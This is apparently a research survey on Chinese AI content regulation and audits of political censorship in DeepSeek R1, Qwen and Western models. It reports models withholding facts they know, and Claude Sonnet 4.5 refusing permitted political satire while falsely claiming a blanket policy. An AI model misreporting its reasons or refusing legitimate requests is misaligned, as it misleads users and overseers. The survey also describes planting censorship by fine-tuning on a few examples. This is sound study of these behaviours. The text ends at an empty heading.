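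### The "Clear and Bright" campaigns

The CAC also enforces its rules through "Clear and Bright" campaigns, each of which targets a chosen set of online problems for several months. It reports very large totals, most of which concern content that people made with AI and posted on social media. Only part of the work concerns models and the companies that run them.

| Action | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products, websites or apps |
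|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, first phase | over 960,000 | over 3,700 | over 3,500 |
| Unlabelled AI content, announced February 2026 | over 543,000 | 13,421 | none reported |
| 2026 campaign, first phase | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 14,000 |
| 2026 campaign, second phase | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | over 2,400 |

The 2025 campaign began in April and dealt mainly with deepfakes, cloned voices and missing AI labels, according to Jiang's *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (2025). Its targets in Shanghai included unregistered services. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) puts the city's total at about 2,700 AI agents, which would be most of the national figure if both were counted the same way. Many of these agents are characters or assistants that someone has set up on a larger platform,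 so the number of "products" is much higher than the number of models.

The totals are also hard to compare. Platforms in Zhejiang province alone reported intercepting 25.5 million pieces of content and user queries during the 2025 campaign, 26 times the national figure for items removed. The national figure evidently leaves out most blocked queries, which are the items most closely related to chatbot screening.

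In February 2026 the regulator announced penalties for accounts that had posted unlabeled AI-generated material, including invented stories and impersonations of public figures. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) describes orders for platforms to tighten inspections but mentions no action against a model.

The 2026 campaign examined the models themselves more closely. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes a four-month drive against AI disinformation, harm to minors and distorted versions of classic literature, with checks on whether large models were registered and how they reviewed content. The first phase concentrated on these checks. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), it targeted unregistered models, weak filters, missing labels and data poisoning,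 which means planting text in training data to manipulate a model's later output. Officials also had nine open datasets taken down, but did not name them or explain what was wrong with them.

According to the CAC, several developers changed their systems during this phase. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of content against digital fingerprints of known material. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, built a review model that rechecks conversations in which the user's intent reverses over several turns. This addresses a weakness in the national standard, whose test questions do not include such tricks. DeepSeek added software that screens data, as it is collected and cleaned, for samples planted to manipulate the model. In Zhejiang, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, officials reviewed companies' training data and filters and had them retest their models frequently.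 The CAC gave no before-and-after measurements, so it's impossible to tell how much any of this changed the answers people receive.

The second phase returned to what users post. Of the seven groups of cases in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), six concern social media accounts, for offences such as fake disaster footage, face-swapping and disturbing cartoons for children. The figures of 5.61 million items and 49,000 accounts come from this phase and do not count chatbot answers. The CAC also said that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie had tightened checks on training data and restricted forbidden outputs, but again gave no figures.

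### Penalties for AI companies

Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take down unregistered public services, especially those with many users or illegal content. App stores also help enforce registration, so a company that skips it has trouble reaching users even if no official ever contacts it. Huawei's store now checks for registration before it lists a generative AI app, and every live app must display the name and registration number of the model it uses.

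Criminal cases are rarer. Chambers cites one in which prosecutors charged the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, over pornographic content the AI generated. The seventh group of cases in the CAC's second-phase announcement also concerned AI products, whose agents displayed or produced sexual and other material harmful to minors. The penalties for refusing to fix the problem were warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

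None of the cases the CAC publicised in that phase involved a chatbot's answer to a political question. Tests before launch may catch most unacceptable answers, or officials may deal with them privately. Guangdong's cyberspace office reported using on-site supervision and disciplinary interviews during the first phase. Companies therefore have little public precedent for how wrong a political answer must be to bring a penalty.

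### A new law on ethnic unity

The content that companies must screen can change even if the AI rules do not. The national standard's list of political risks ends with a catch-all for anything else that Chinese law prohibits, so a new ban in another field applies to training data and answers as soon as it takes effect.

Article 31 of the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, in force since 1 July 2026, forbids any organisation or person to make or spread content that undermines "ethnic unity and progress", such as ethnic hatred and discrimination. Online operators that find such content among their users' posts must stop transmitting it, delete it, keep a record and report it. Wei (2026) compares the final text with two earlier drafts and shows that lawmakers added the explicit duties to stop and delete in the second draft. Under Article 61, an operator that neglects these duties must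 first correct the failure, and faces punishment if it refuses or the case is serious.

The duty to delete applies to what users post, but the ban on making such content is general. The Interim Measures treat a provider as the producer of its model's output, so the ban probably covers a chatbot's answers too.

Much of what the Ethnic Unity Law bans was already illegal. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, trace the ban on inciting ethnic hatred to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, and a rule against content that undermines ethnic unity to 2020. The new law also makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents to teach children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. The government says the aim is a shared national identity, while rights groups see the law as a way to assimilate minorities into the culture of the Han majority.

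The questions that are difficult for a chatbot are now more ordinary. A parent might ask whether a Tibetan child learns better in Tibetan or in Mandarin. Research on schooling in a first language bears directly on the answer, but a company could worry that summarizing it would count as undermining unity, and the law does not settle whether it would. A cautious company would add terms to its keyword library within the week, write new test questions by the end of the month and give its annotators new model answers. Article 31 also encourages online services to produce material that celebrates unity, which the company could use instead of an independent account.

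Screening works less well in China's minority languages. Lopez and Ottinger found that the models they tested would still write hate speech on request in languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. They argue that the state has built up data in minority languages, but that commercial models have not yet benefited from it. The national standard sets no minimum number of test questions per language, so it does little to expose the gap.

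## DeepSeek-R1: separating the app's filters from the model's own training

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 through a free chatbot app and a programming interface, and as open-weight files. Researchers could therefore test the same model with and without the company's filters. R1 also showed its reasoning, so they could check whether its answers left out anything that appeared there. DeepSeek has since released newer models, but R1 is still the best-documented case of political screening at several layers.

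### Answers that disappeared in the app

In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) reports that when early users asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began to type out an account of the massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." It did the same after writing several paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs.

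A model cannot delete text that is already on the screen, so a separate program must have removed these answers. Ablove and colleagues decrypted traffic that confirms this, though it came from DeepSeek's V3 model, not R1. When the service blocked an answer, the server sent a signal that a content filter had stopped it, and by then the user's computer had usually received almost the whole text. The filter repeatedly removed answers to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because they contained Xi Jinping's name.

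DeepSeek blocked answers more often when it searched the web. Among questions that it didn't block immediately, users received an answer 88% of the time when the service skipped the search and 22% of the time when it completed one. The search results may have added more forbidden names to the answers, or the service may have searched mainly for questions about sensitive events.

Some of the apologies came from the model itself, and their wording helps distinguish them from the filter's. Ablove and colleagues recorded 36 replies from DeepSeek that began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and described the model as a "helpful and harmless" assistant. The traffic for these replies contained a complete refusal and no filter signal. One such reply came in response to a question about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that led to the famine of 1959–61.

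Radio Free Asia (RFA), a broadcaster funded by the US government, probably encountered both the app's filters and the model's training in one short test. *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (RFA, 2025) reports that the app answered one question in English with the "helpful and harmless" refusal. Asked the same question in Chinese, it responded with remarks about learning from history and the "Chinese dream". When RFA asked in English whether Xi was a dictator, the app gave the "beyond my current scope" message.

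### Errors from the programming interface

Developers who use the programming interface avoid the app, but their requests still go through DeepSeek's servers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used this interface in February and March 2025 for their audit of R1, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They submitted 646 politically sensitive topics in Chinese. The server returned error 400 with the message "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and an empty reply for another eight. The researchers received none of the model's reasoning for these 12 topics.

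The four errors are good evidence of a filter outside the model, because the server rejected each request and returned no text from R1. DeepSeek's Chinese list of error codes, *错误码*, does not mention such a filter. It explains code 400 only as a badly formatted request and advises developers to change the request as the error message suggests.

The eight empty replies could have come from a filter or a server fault. None of the 20 harmless comparison topics produced an empty reply, but this is only weak evidence of a filter. If empty replies occurred at random at the same rate, a set of 20 topics would have none almost 80% of the time.

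Together the errors and empty replies affected 1.9% of the topics. In Ablove and colleagues' test, DeepSeek's web chat had blocked more than a third of the question versions at least once. The two studies used different questions and models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that DeepSeek filtered its app much more heavily than its interface for developers.

### The model without outside filters

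Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the open-weight model to find out what censorship remained without the company's filters. They used 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet and archived by China Digital Times to define 96 sensitive subjects. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 1,164 questions about these subjects and gathered many more from posts on Reddit and Twitter.

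They then removed any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe or harmful. This separated political screening from ordinary safety refusals, which most companies' models share. An older set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party had mixed the two, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused to answer about 83% of the prompts.

In the last step, the researchers put the remaining prompts to R1 and kept only those it censored, which left 10,030 in English. Because of this selection, R1's censorship rate on the set is 100%, which doesn't show how often it censors sensitive questions in general. To estimate that, the researchers had another OpenAI model write 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of the 96 subjects, and kept them all. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 subjects, and more than 90% on 86 subjects. The lowest rate was two thirds, for questions about the Great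 Leap Forward.

R1 refused outright to answer only 2.7% of the 10,030 prompts, or about 270. To the other 97.3% it gave a stock answer that praised China or stated the government's position. Asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and looked forward to reunification under the Party. It used "we" when stating the government's view and gave no history of the movement.

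R1 normally reasoned at length before answering, but it left the reasoning section empty in both kinds of reply. When the researchers made the model start with reasoning, it gave full answers to 97.9% of the same prompts. The stock answers therefore look like a learned reflex to certain questions. They also depended on the task. The researchers translated the 1,965 deleted articles into English and asked R1 to summarise them or translate them into another language, then did the same with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They found no censorship in either task. A filter for forbidden words would have blocked many of these requests, since the articles were full of them.

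Naseh and colleagues also tried the prompts in other languages and on other models.

| Model | Language | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 13.4% |
| Six small models trained on R1's output | English | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B | English | 0.13% (clear refusals only) |

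When asked in Farsi, R1 answered nearly 3,900 of the prompts it had censored in English. Some drop in the censorship rate was likely, because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 censored in English. But the rate in Chinese stayed close to 100%, even though the prompts were not chosen for their Chinese results, so the lower rates in Korean and Farsi are probably real. DeepSeek may have trained the behavior mostly on Chinese and English examples, so that it carried over only partly to other languages.

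Alibaba works under the same Chinese rules, yet its reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, most of them about June 1989. R1 refused about 270. Neither count includes answers that gave the official framing. Naseh and colleagues found no strong pattern of censorship in the downloaded QwQ model, but Alibaba's web chat was much stricter with the same model. Alibaba seems to have relied mainly on filters around QwQ, whereas DeepSeek also trained R1 to avoid the questions.

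### Where in training the behavior came from

Without the company's filters, the cause must be either the model's training or the software that runs it. The comparison with V3 suggests post-training. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pre-trained base as V3, so gaps in the pre-training data would have affected both models, but V3 censored only about a seventh as many of the prompts. The prompts were chosen because R1 had censored them, which exaggerates the difference but is unlikely to account for all of it.

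The six small models support the same conclusion. DeepSeek made them by distillation, training versions of Qwen and Meta's open-weight model Llama on about 800,000 examples. They learned much of R1's skill at mathematics and coding but hardly any of its censorship, perhaps because the examples included few political questions. Meyer ran one of them on a laptop, and it discussed the Tiananmen massacre and the Uyghurs. It would not say whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. Few people had a computer that could run the full R1, so some early reports that R1 was uncensored when run at home probably described these smaller models.

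Naseh and colleagues then tested how little training it takes to create such behavior. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added between one and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 added, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it did so for 82% of the questions, or 98.5% when all ten examples used the same refusal sentence.

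The censorship also spread to other political subjects, and on some science questions the model no longer reasoned before answering. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer could add this kind of screening with very little loss of measured ability and might not notice these side effects in ordinary tests. The experiment does not prove that DeepSeek used such examples, because the company has not published R1's full training data.

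One result casts some doubt on the idea that R1's weights alone determine its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far each model's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects differed from those of a group of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed clearly, but those of a copy of R1 on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither copy differed clearly from the group.

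AWS may have run the model with different settings or instructions. If its software made R1 start with reasoning, for instance, most of the stock answers would probably have disappeared, as they did for Naseh and colleagues. Whatever the reason, researchers need to record how they accessed the model.

### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara audited R1 for omissions that a count of refusals would not show. They too drew their topics from China Digital Times, and asked R1 to "comment on this social issue in China" for each one. The 20 comparison topics, such as the September 11 attacks and global warming, were unrelated to the Chinese government.

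For each topic, the researchers counted how many of its terms appeared in R1's reasoning and how many appeared in the answer. The relevance score is the second count as a percentage of the first. If the topic is "Hong Kong protests" and the reasoning uses both terms, an answer that mentions Hong Kong but not the protests scores 50, and one that mentions only social harmony scores 0.

R1 scored 0 on 72 of the 646 topics (11.1%). Including the 12 errors and empty replies, 13% of topics showed some form of suppression. None of the 20 comparison topics scored 0, but with so few topics this would happen by chance about one time in ten even if the true rate were the same. The overall distribution of scores is stronger evidence, because scores were lower for sensitive topics than for comparison topics, both for specific events (p = 0.001) and for general issues (p = 0.029).

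Suppression was most common on legal institutions, politics and history, and the researchers found none on technology or the rural environment. The answers that scored 0 mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action.

The audit found much less suppression than *R1dacted*, partly because of how suppression was counted. A stock answer about Taiwan that repeats the word "Taiwan" gets a good relevance score, even if it reveals little. The wording of the prompts may also have mattered, since R1 still reasoned when asked to comment on an issue, but not when Naseh and colleagues asked it direct questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that *R1dacted* tested distilled models with stricter moderation. That is a weaker explanation, because *R1dacted*'s main results came from the full R1 and the distilled models censored almost nothing.

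The researchers also tried to estimate what R1 would have answered if it had followed its own reasoning. They gave each reasoning text to V3 and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. On specific events, the expected answers often contained words such as "transparency", "facts" and "policy" that R1's actual answers lacked. On general issues, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more than V3 did. Both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

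This part of the audit is weaker. R1 writes its reasoning and its answer in one continuous text, so V3 is a separate model rather than a missing stage of R1's process. V3 may also have reviewed the reasoning instead of answering the original request. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", which are typical of feedback on a draft. Words like "innovation" are common in any Chinese writing about policy, so they are at most weak evidence of propaganda.

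### Does the model know what it withholds?

If a model includes facts in its reasoning but omits them from its answer, this can show that it is withholding information it is able to produce. Naseh and colleagues reproduce the clearest published example, in which Alibaba's QwQ was asked to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square. Its reasoning included the facts that the protests began in April 1989, students were mourning the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, the government declared martial law and many people died in the crackdown of 3–4 June. QwQ then wrote that it could not discuss sensitive Chinese politics and planned a reply without "specific numbers or controversial details". The final answer called the topic "highly sensitive and politically complex" and advised the user to consult other sources.

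These facts are correct and the user had not supplied them, so the model must have learned them. The researchers ran QwQ without Alibaba's web filters, so a separate program is unlikely to have caused the refusal. The reasoning is less reliable as an explanation of why the model refused, because in the same passage QwQ mistook "Deepseek" for its own name. Its statement about what it was allowed to discuss could be wrong too.

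The 72 topics in the R1 audit do not show the model's knowledge in the same way, because the relevance score counts only words from the prompt, and a model can repeat a scandal's name in its reasoning without knowing anything about it. To show that R1 withheld a fact, researchers would need to find that fact in the reasoning, check it against an independent source and confirm that the answer left it out. They would also need to run the model locally, since a filter on DeepSeek's servers could change the answer after R1 writes it.

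Making R1 reason before it answers gives better evidence about the model. Naseh and colleagues compared the answers R1 gave this way with those of R1-1776, a version that the American search company Perplexity had retrained on 40,000 prompts to remove the censorship. R1-1776 censored none of its answers to the 10,030 prompts. But when two OpenAI models judged 600 pairs of answers for accuracy, one rated the original R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%.

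One question was about Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident. R1 correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, while R1-1776 wrongly called him a student leader in 1989. R1 could hardly have got this right without learning something about Qin in training. The retraining seems to have made the model more willing to talk about such people but not better informed about them.

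Reasoning does not have this effect on every screened model. Casademunt and colleagues found that turning it on made little difference to how honestly Qwen3 models answered. But when asked to judge whether their own answers were false, the same models did almost as well as an uncensored model, which is further evidence that they had learned the facts. The researchers did not run that test on R1, but other techniques that made Qwen3's answers more truthful also worked on R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update. If "knowing" a fact means being able to produce it under other conditions, R1 knew much of what it withheld, though researchers have to establish this for each subject separately.

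### Later DeepSeek models

The R1-0528 update did not loosen the screening. In its December 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, NIST, the US standards agency, called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

DeepSeek's V4 models still treat China differently from other subjects. In the *InfoOps Bench* propaganda tests of July 2026, V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on harmless political claims but only 18% of those critical of China. V4 Pro's rate was 55 percentage points lower for the requests critical of China. It is unclear from these results whether the model or a filter on DeepSeek's servers caused the drop. Finding out would require comparing the hosted and downloaded versions, as researchers did with R1.

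## Audits comparing Chinese and foreign models

R1 is one model from one company, so other Chinese models may behave differently. To find out, researchers ask models from several countries the same political questions and compare the replies. Pan and Xu published the main academic comparison in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026.

The researchers wrote 145 questions in June 2023, all in the form "Please tell me about ...". The subjects came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before blocking the whole edition in 2015. The subjects include Tank Man and the mass detentions in Xinjiang, but also Xi Jinping, China's charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

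Pan and Xu put the questions to nine models through APIs. Seven dated from 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025. Nearly every model answered the full list in 100 separate conversations, with the questions in a new random order each time.

| Model | Developed in | Refusals in Chinese | Average length without refusals (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | China | 60% | 337 |
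| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 386–425 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 244–251 |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 447 |
| Llama 2 (two versions) | US | up to 2.8% | 318–328 |
| GPT-4 | US | under 2.8% | 382–390 |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 513–518 |
| GPT-4o | US | 0% | 965–998 |

The Chinese models refused most often when asked about democratic movements such as the 1989 protests. Baichuan's next most frequent refusals were on Uyghurs and Tibetans, then protests and civic groups, then religion. Questions about Chinese leaders and historical events produced few refusals.

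The Chinese models also gave shorter replies. Baichuan's averaged 172 characters, but that figure includes its many refusals, which are short. Once Pan and Xu removed the refusals, ChatGLM wrote more than GPT-4, and DeepSeek wrote about as much as GPT-4. Much of the remaining gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly twice as much as any other model. Length is therefore weaker evidence of screening than refusals.

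Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to state that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, and Ernie Bot's rate was about 12 percentage points above GPT-3.5's. One such answer described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese nuclear scientist. In another, a Chinese model disputed the question, replying that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist.

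The rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 8% for Baichuan and ChatGLM, within the 6% to 10% range of the GPT models. Baichuan's rate makes it look more accurate than it was, because it refused 60% of the questions and so had fewer chances to get one wrong. If the rates cover all replies, as they seem to, about a fifth of the answers Baichuan gave were completely inaccurate, as were about a third of DeepSeek's. The automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so a difference of one or two percentage points between models means little.

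### Is regulation the cause?

Chinese companies might produce such models even without political rules, because they train on different text, serve different customers and often have less computing power. Pan and Xu checked these explanations in three ways.

The researchers first looked at 30 questions on less sensitive subjects that Chinese media can discuss or that the government publicises its own account of. If Chinese models were simply worse, or built for customers who wanted shorter answers, they should have done badly on these questions too. But they refused far fewer of them, and their answers were about as long as those of most foreign models, which is good evidence against a general weakness.

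The test on the 30 subjects is weaker evidence against gaps in the training data. Pan and Xu confirmed their choice of subjects by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them. Subjects that are easy to find on Baidu are probably also common in Chinese training text. A model that had read little about dissidents might therefore do well on these 30 questions and badly on the rest, even if nobody had trained it to refuse. The method for counting refusals adds to the problem because its list of phrases includes "I do not know", so an honest admission of ignorance would count as a refusal.

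Comparing the models' answers in Chinese and English addresses this objection better. Missing Chinese text may contribute to the gap between Chinese and foreign models, but it can't explain most of it. If it did, the models should have done much better in English, where foreign accounts of the same events are plentiful. Every model refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models.

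The effect of language also varies between models. Willison (2024), in *9th June 2024*, quotes a test in which Alibaba's Qwen 2 refused over 80% fewer requests in Chinese than in English. Its Chinese replies included lectures and "indignant nationalist propaganda", so fewer refusals did not mean more open answers.

The third check was timing. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu used came out before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused much less than the three Chinese models released later. The foreign models changed little over the same period. This fits the rules having caused the refusals, but it rests on one early model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

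The paper states that its study is observational and cannot prove that regulation caused the differences, because it compares existing models at one point in time. The registration process and the national standard make regulation a much more likely cause than the refusal counts alone would.

### Fewer refusals, more official positions

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports tests by Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models. Vals asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China, in English, Russian, Spanish, and both simplified and traditional Chinese. DeepSeek's latest model still often refused to answer. The other recent Chinese models rarely refused, and often endorsed the Chinese government's position.

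Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* had described a similar shift in February 2026, from reports of models refusing to discuss Tiananmen to evidence of subtly pro-Beijing answers. The national standard's limit on refusals gives companies a reason to replace refusals with such answers, but Ozerov's tests do not show whether companies changed their models for that reason.

Vals scored each answer's "pro-China lean" on a scale from −1 to +1. An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, portrays the government favourably by the standards of a Western liberal democracy, or favours government authority on a question of values. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max were at the pro-China end of the ranking, and xAI's Grok 4.7 was at the other end.

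Chinese and foreign models overlapped in how pro-China their answers were. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranked as less pro-China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated Communist Party narratives. Some Chinese models criticised the Chinese government directly. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and wrote that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented the violations extensively.

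The same model could give quite different answers under different conditions:

- **Language.** Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, probably in part because of the state media in Chinese training text. The difference was much larger in the Chinese models.
- **Stated location.** Vals added a hidden instruction saying that a company in a particular country was using the model. Naming the United States generally made Chinese models less pro-China.
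- **Answer format.** Forcing a yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially.
- **Use as an agent.** Vals also ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, which lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Refusals and official positions both typically became less common.

These shifts make it hard to describe any of the models with a single score. A Chinese student using a chat app and an American programmer using a coding agent could ask the same model about Taiwan and get different answers.

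Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a harsher assessment on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech account of the benchmark, the company chose 967 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. Its scoring system sorted the answers into balanced explanations, official positions, evasions and refusals. The six Chinese models, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, gave balanced answers to 17% to 41% of the questions, but most of their answers to general questions unrelated to China were balanced.

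The remaining 59% to 83% includes refusals and evasions as well as propaganda. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions, so at most a third of its replies could have repeated the official position. Aleph Alpha and Vals both report that DeepSeek still refuses far more than its Chinese competitors do.

Aleph Alpha also found the Party line in 17% of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek and Qwen models had written about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples in its later training, and Aleph Alpha blames these examples. That is possible, given how few censored answers it took to change a small Qwen model's replies about Taiwan, but confirming it would require retraining Nemotron without the examples.

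### Three sets of results on Qwen

In October 2026, CBS News reported on research that found Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. CBS also wrote that the model "has no memory of Tiananmen Square". Casademunt and colleagues had drawn correct accounts of the killings there from Qwen3 models, although CBS's wording suggests that Qwen never learned about them.

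*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes figures that two companies published for Qwen later that month. Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (86.7%) to be censored. Pan and Xu's list has 115 sensitive questions, and the difference is unexplained. Interpretic then edited the model's weights to remove the censorship, and only four answers from the edited version failed.

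The 86.7% figure is far above the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, but it does not show that Chinese models have become more restrictive. The 36% counts only refusals, while "censored" can also include evasions and official positions. Pan and Xu's rate also covers all 145 questions, including the 30 easier ones.

The other company, Hirundo, wrote its own 500 questions. It found censorship, bias or propaganda in 46.6% of the answers from Qwen3-Coder, a model for programmers, and in 4.0% after further training to remove the behaviour. The two companies used different Qwen models, questions and judges, so nobody can say which difference caused the gap between 86.7% and 46.6%.

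SpeechMap, a public research project, tested the earlier Qwen3 models in May 2025 and found that they censored topics critical of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less thoroughly in English, and only sometimes in Finnish. DeepSeek's R1 had shown much the same pattern.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measures how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In its December 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. The rates in Spanish and Arabic were minimal. In Chinese, Kimi was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528.

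An earlier CAISI report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI found the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as the American models. The ratio implies that the American models repeated some of them too.

CAISI has since evaluated newer Chinese models, but its main results concern other abilities. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found its capabilities about eight months behind those of the best models. It also tested how well Kimi K3 could exploit software flaws. The talking-point scores from December 2025 therefore describe models that newer versions have since replaced.

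CAISI's scores also look low beside the others, which may be because they leave out refusals. A refusal presumably would not raise a score for agreement with Party talking points, whereas Aleph Alpha counts every refusal against the model. A model that agrees with 26% of the talking points is therefore not necessarily less restricted than one that gives balanced answers to only 17% of questions.

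### American models and authoritarian leaders

American developers have no legal duty to protect foreign rulers from criticism, but some of their models refuse to criticise those rulers. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports tests of ten models in March 2026. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on what people may post, and this was its first study of language models.

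The Board chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each, it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It asked every model five times for a protest flyer and five times for a satirical limerick about each target. The Board sent all the requests in English from Australia and turned off the cloud providers' optional safety filters.

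On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive countries, but the rates differed widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
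| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and did the same for Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia and King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. It wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Some of its refusals falsely stated that it never made such material about any political leader. Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer about Xi and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, and once mentioned that criticism of leaders could be illegal in China, although the user was in Australia.

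Two other sets of requests suggest that these models do not simply favor authoritarian governments. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the models refused an average of 41% of the time for both groups of places. Models that answered were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, and often cited human rights as a reason not to support the restrictive ones. But they were less likely to endorse joining a protest in the restrictive countries, mostly because of the danger. The models refused requests involving violence more than 90% of the time for both groups.

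The refusals could therefore come from a general caution about putting people at risk, from patterns in the training data, or from deliberate restrictions, and the Board could not determine which. Models' explanations of their refusals are poor evidence of the cause, as Claude Sonnet's supposed policy on world leaders shows.

Taiwan complicates the link between speech laws and refusals because it protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Beijing does not object to criticism of Taiwan's government, so Chinese rules probably do not explain the refusals. The model may have learned to be careful with anything connected to the dispute between China and Taiwan.

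The Board's breakdown for Taiwan also appears to contain an error. It gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25%, although the model refused nothing in the main results. The figures in that row match DeepSeek-V3.2's overall rate, and several other rows also match a model other than the one named, so some of the labels are probably swapped. Claude Sonnet's figures are consistent with the main results.

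The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* notes that Meta funds the Board. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did badly, with a 30-point gap, so the study shows no obvious sign of favouritism. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

All ten models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. In the *InfoOps Bench* tests of July 2026, Claude Opus 5 complied more often when claims were critical of China than when they were harmless. Those tests used different tasks, so the result does not prove that Anthropic fixed the problem. The Board's results show why an audit of Chinese models needs foreign models for comparison. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each refused 30% of requests about the restrictive countries, while DeepSeek's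 two models refused 30% and 35%. Without the foreign models' results, DeepSeek's refusals would look like Chinese censorship.

### How the design of a test changes its result

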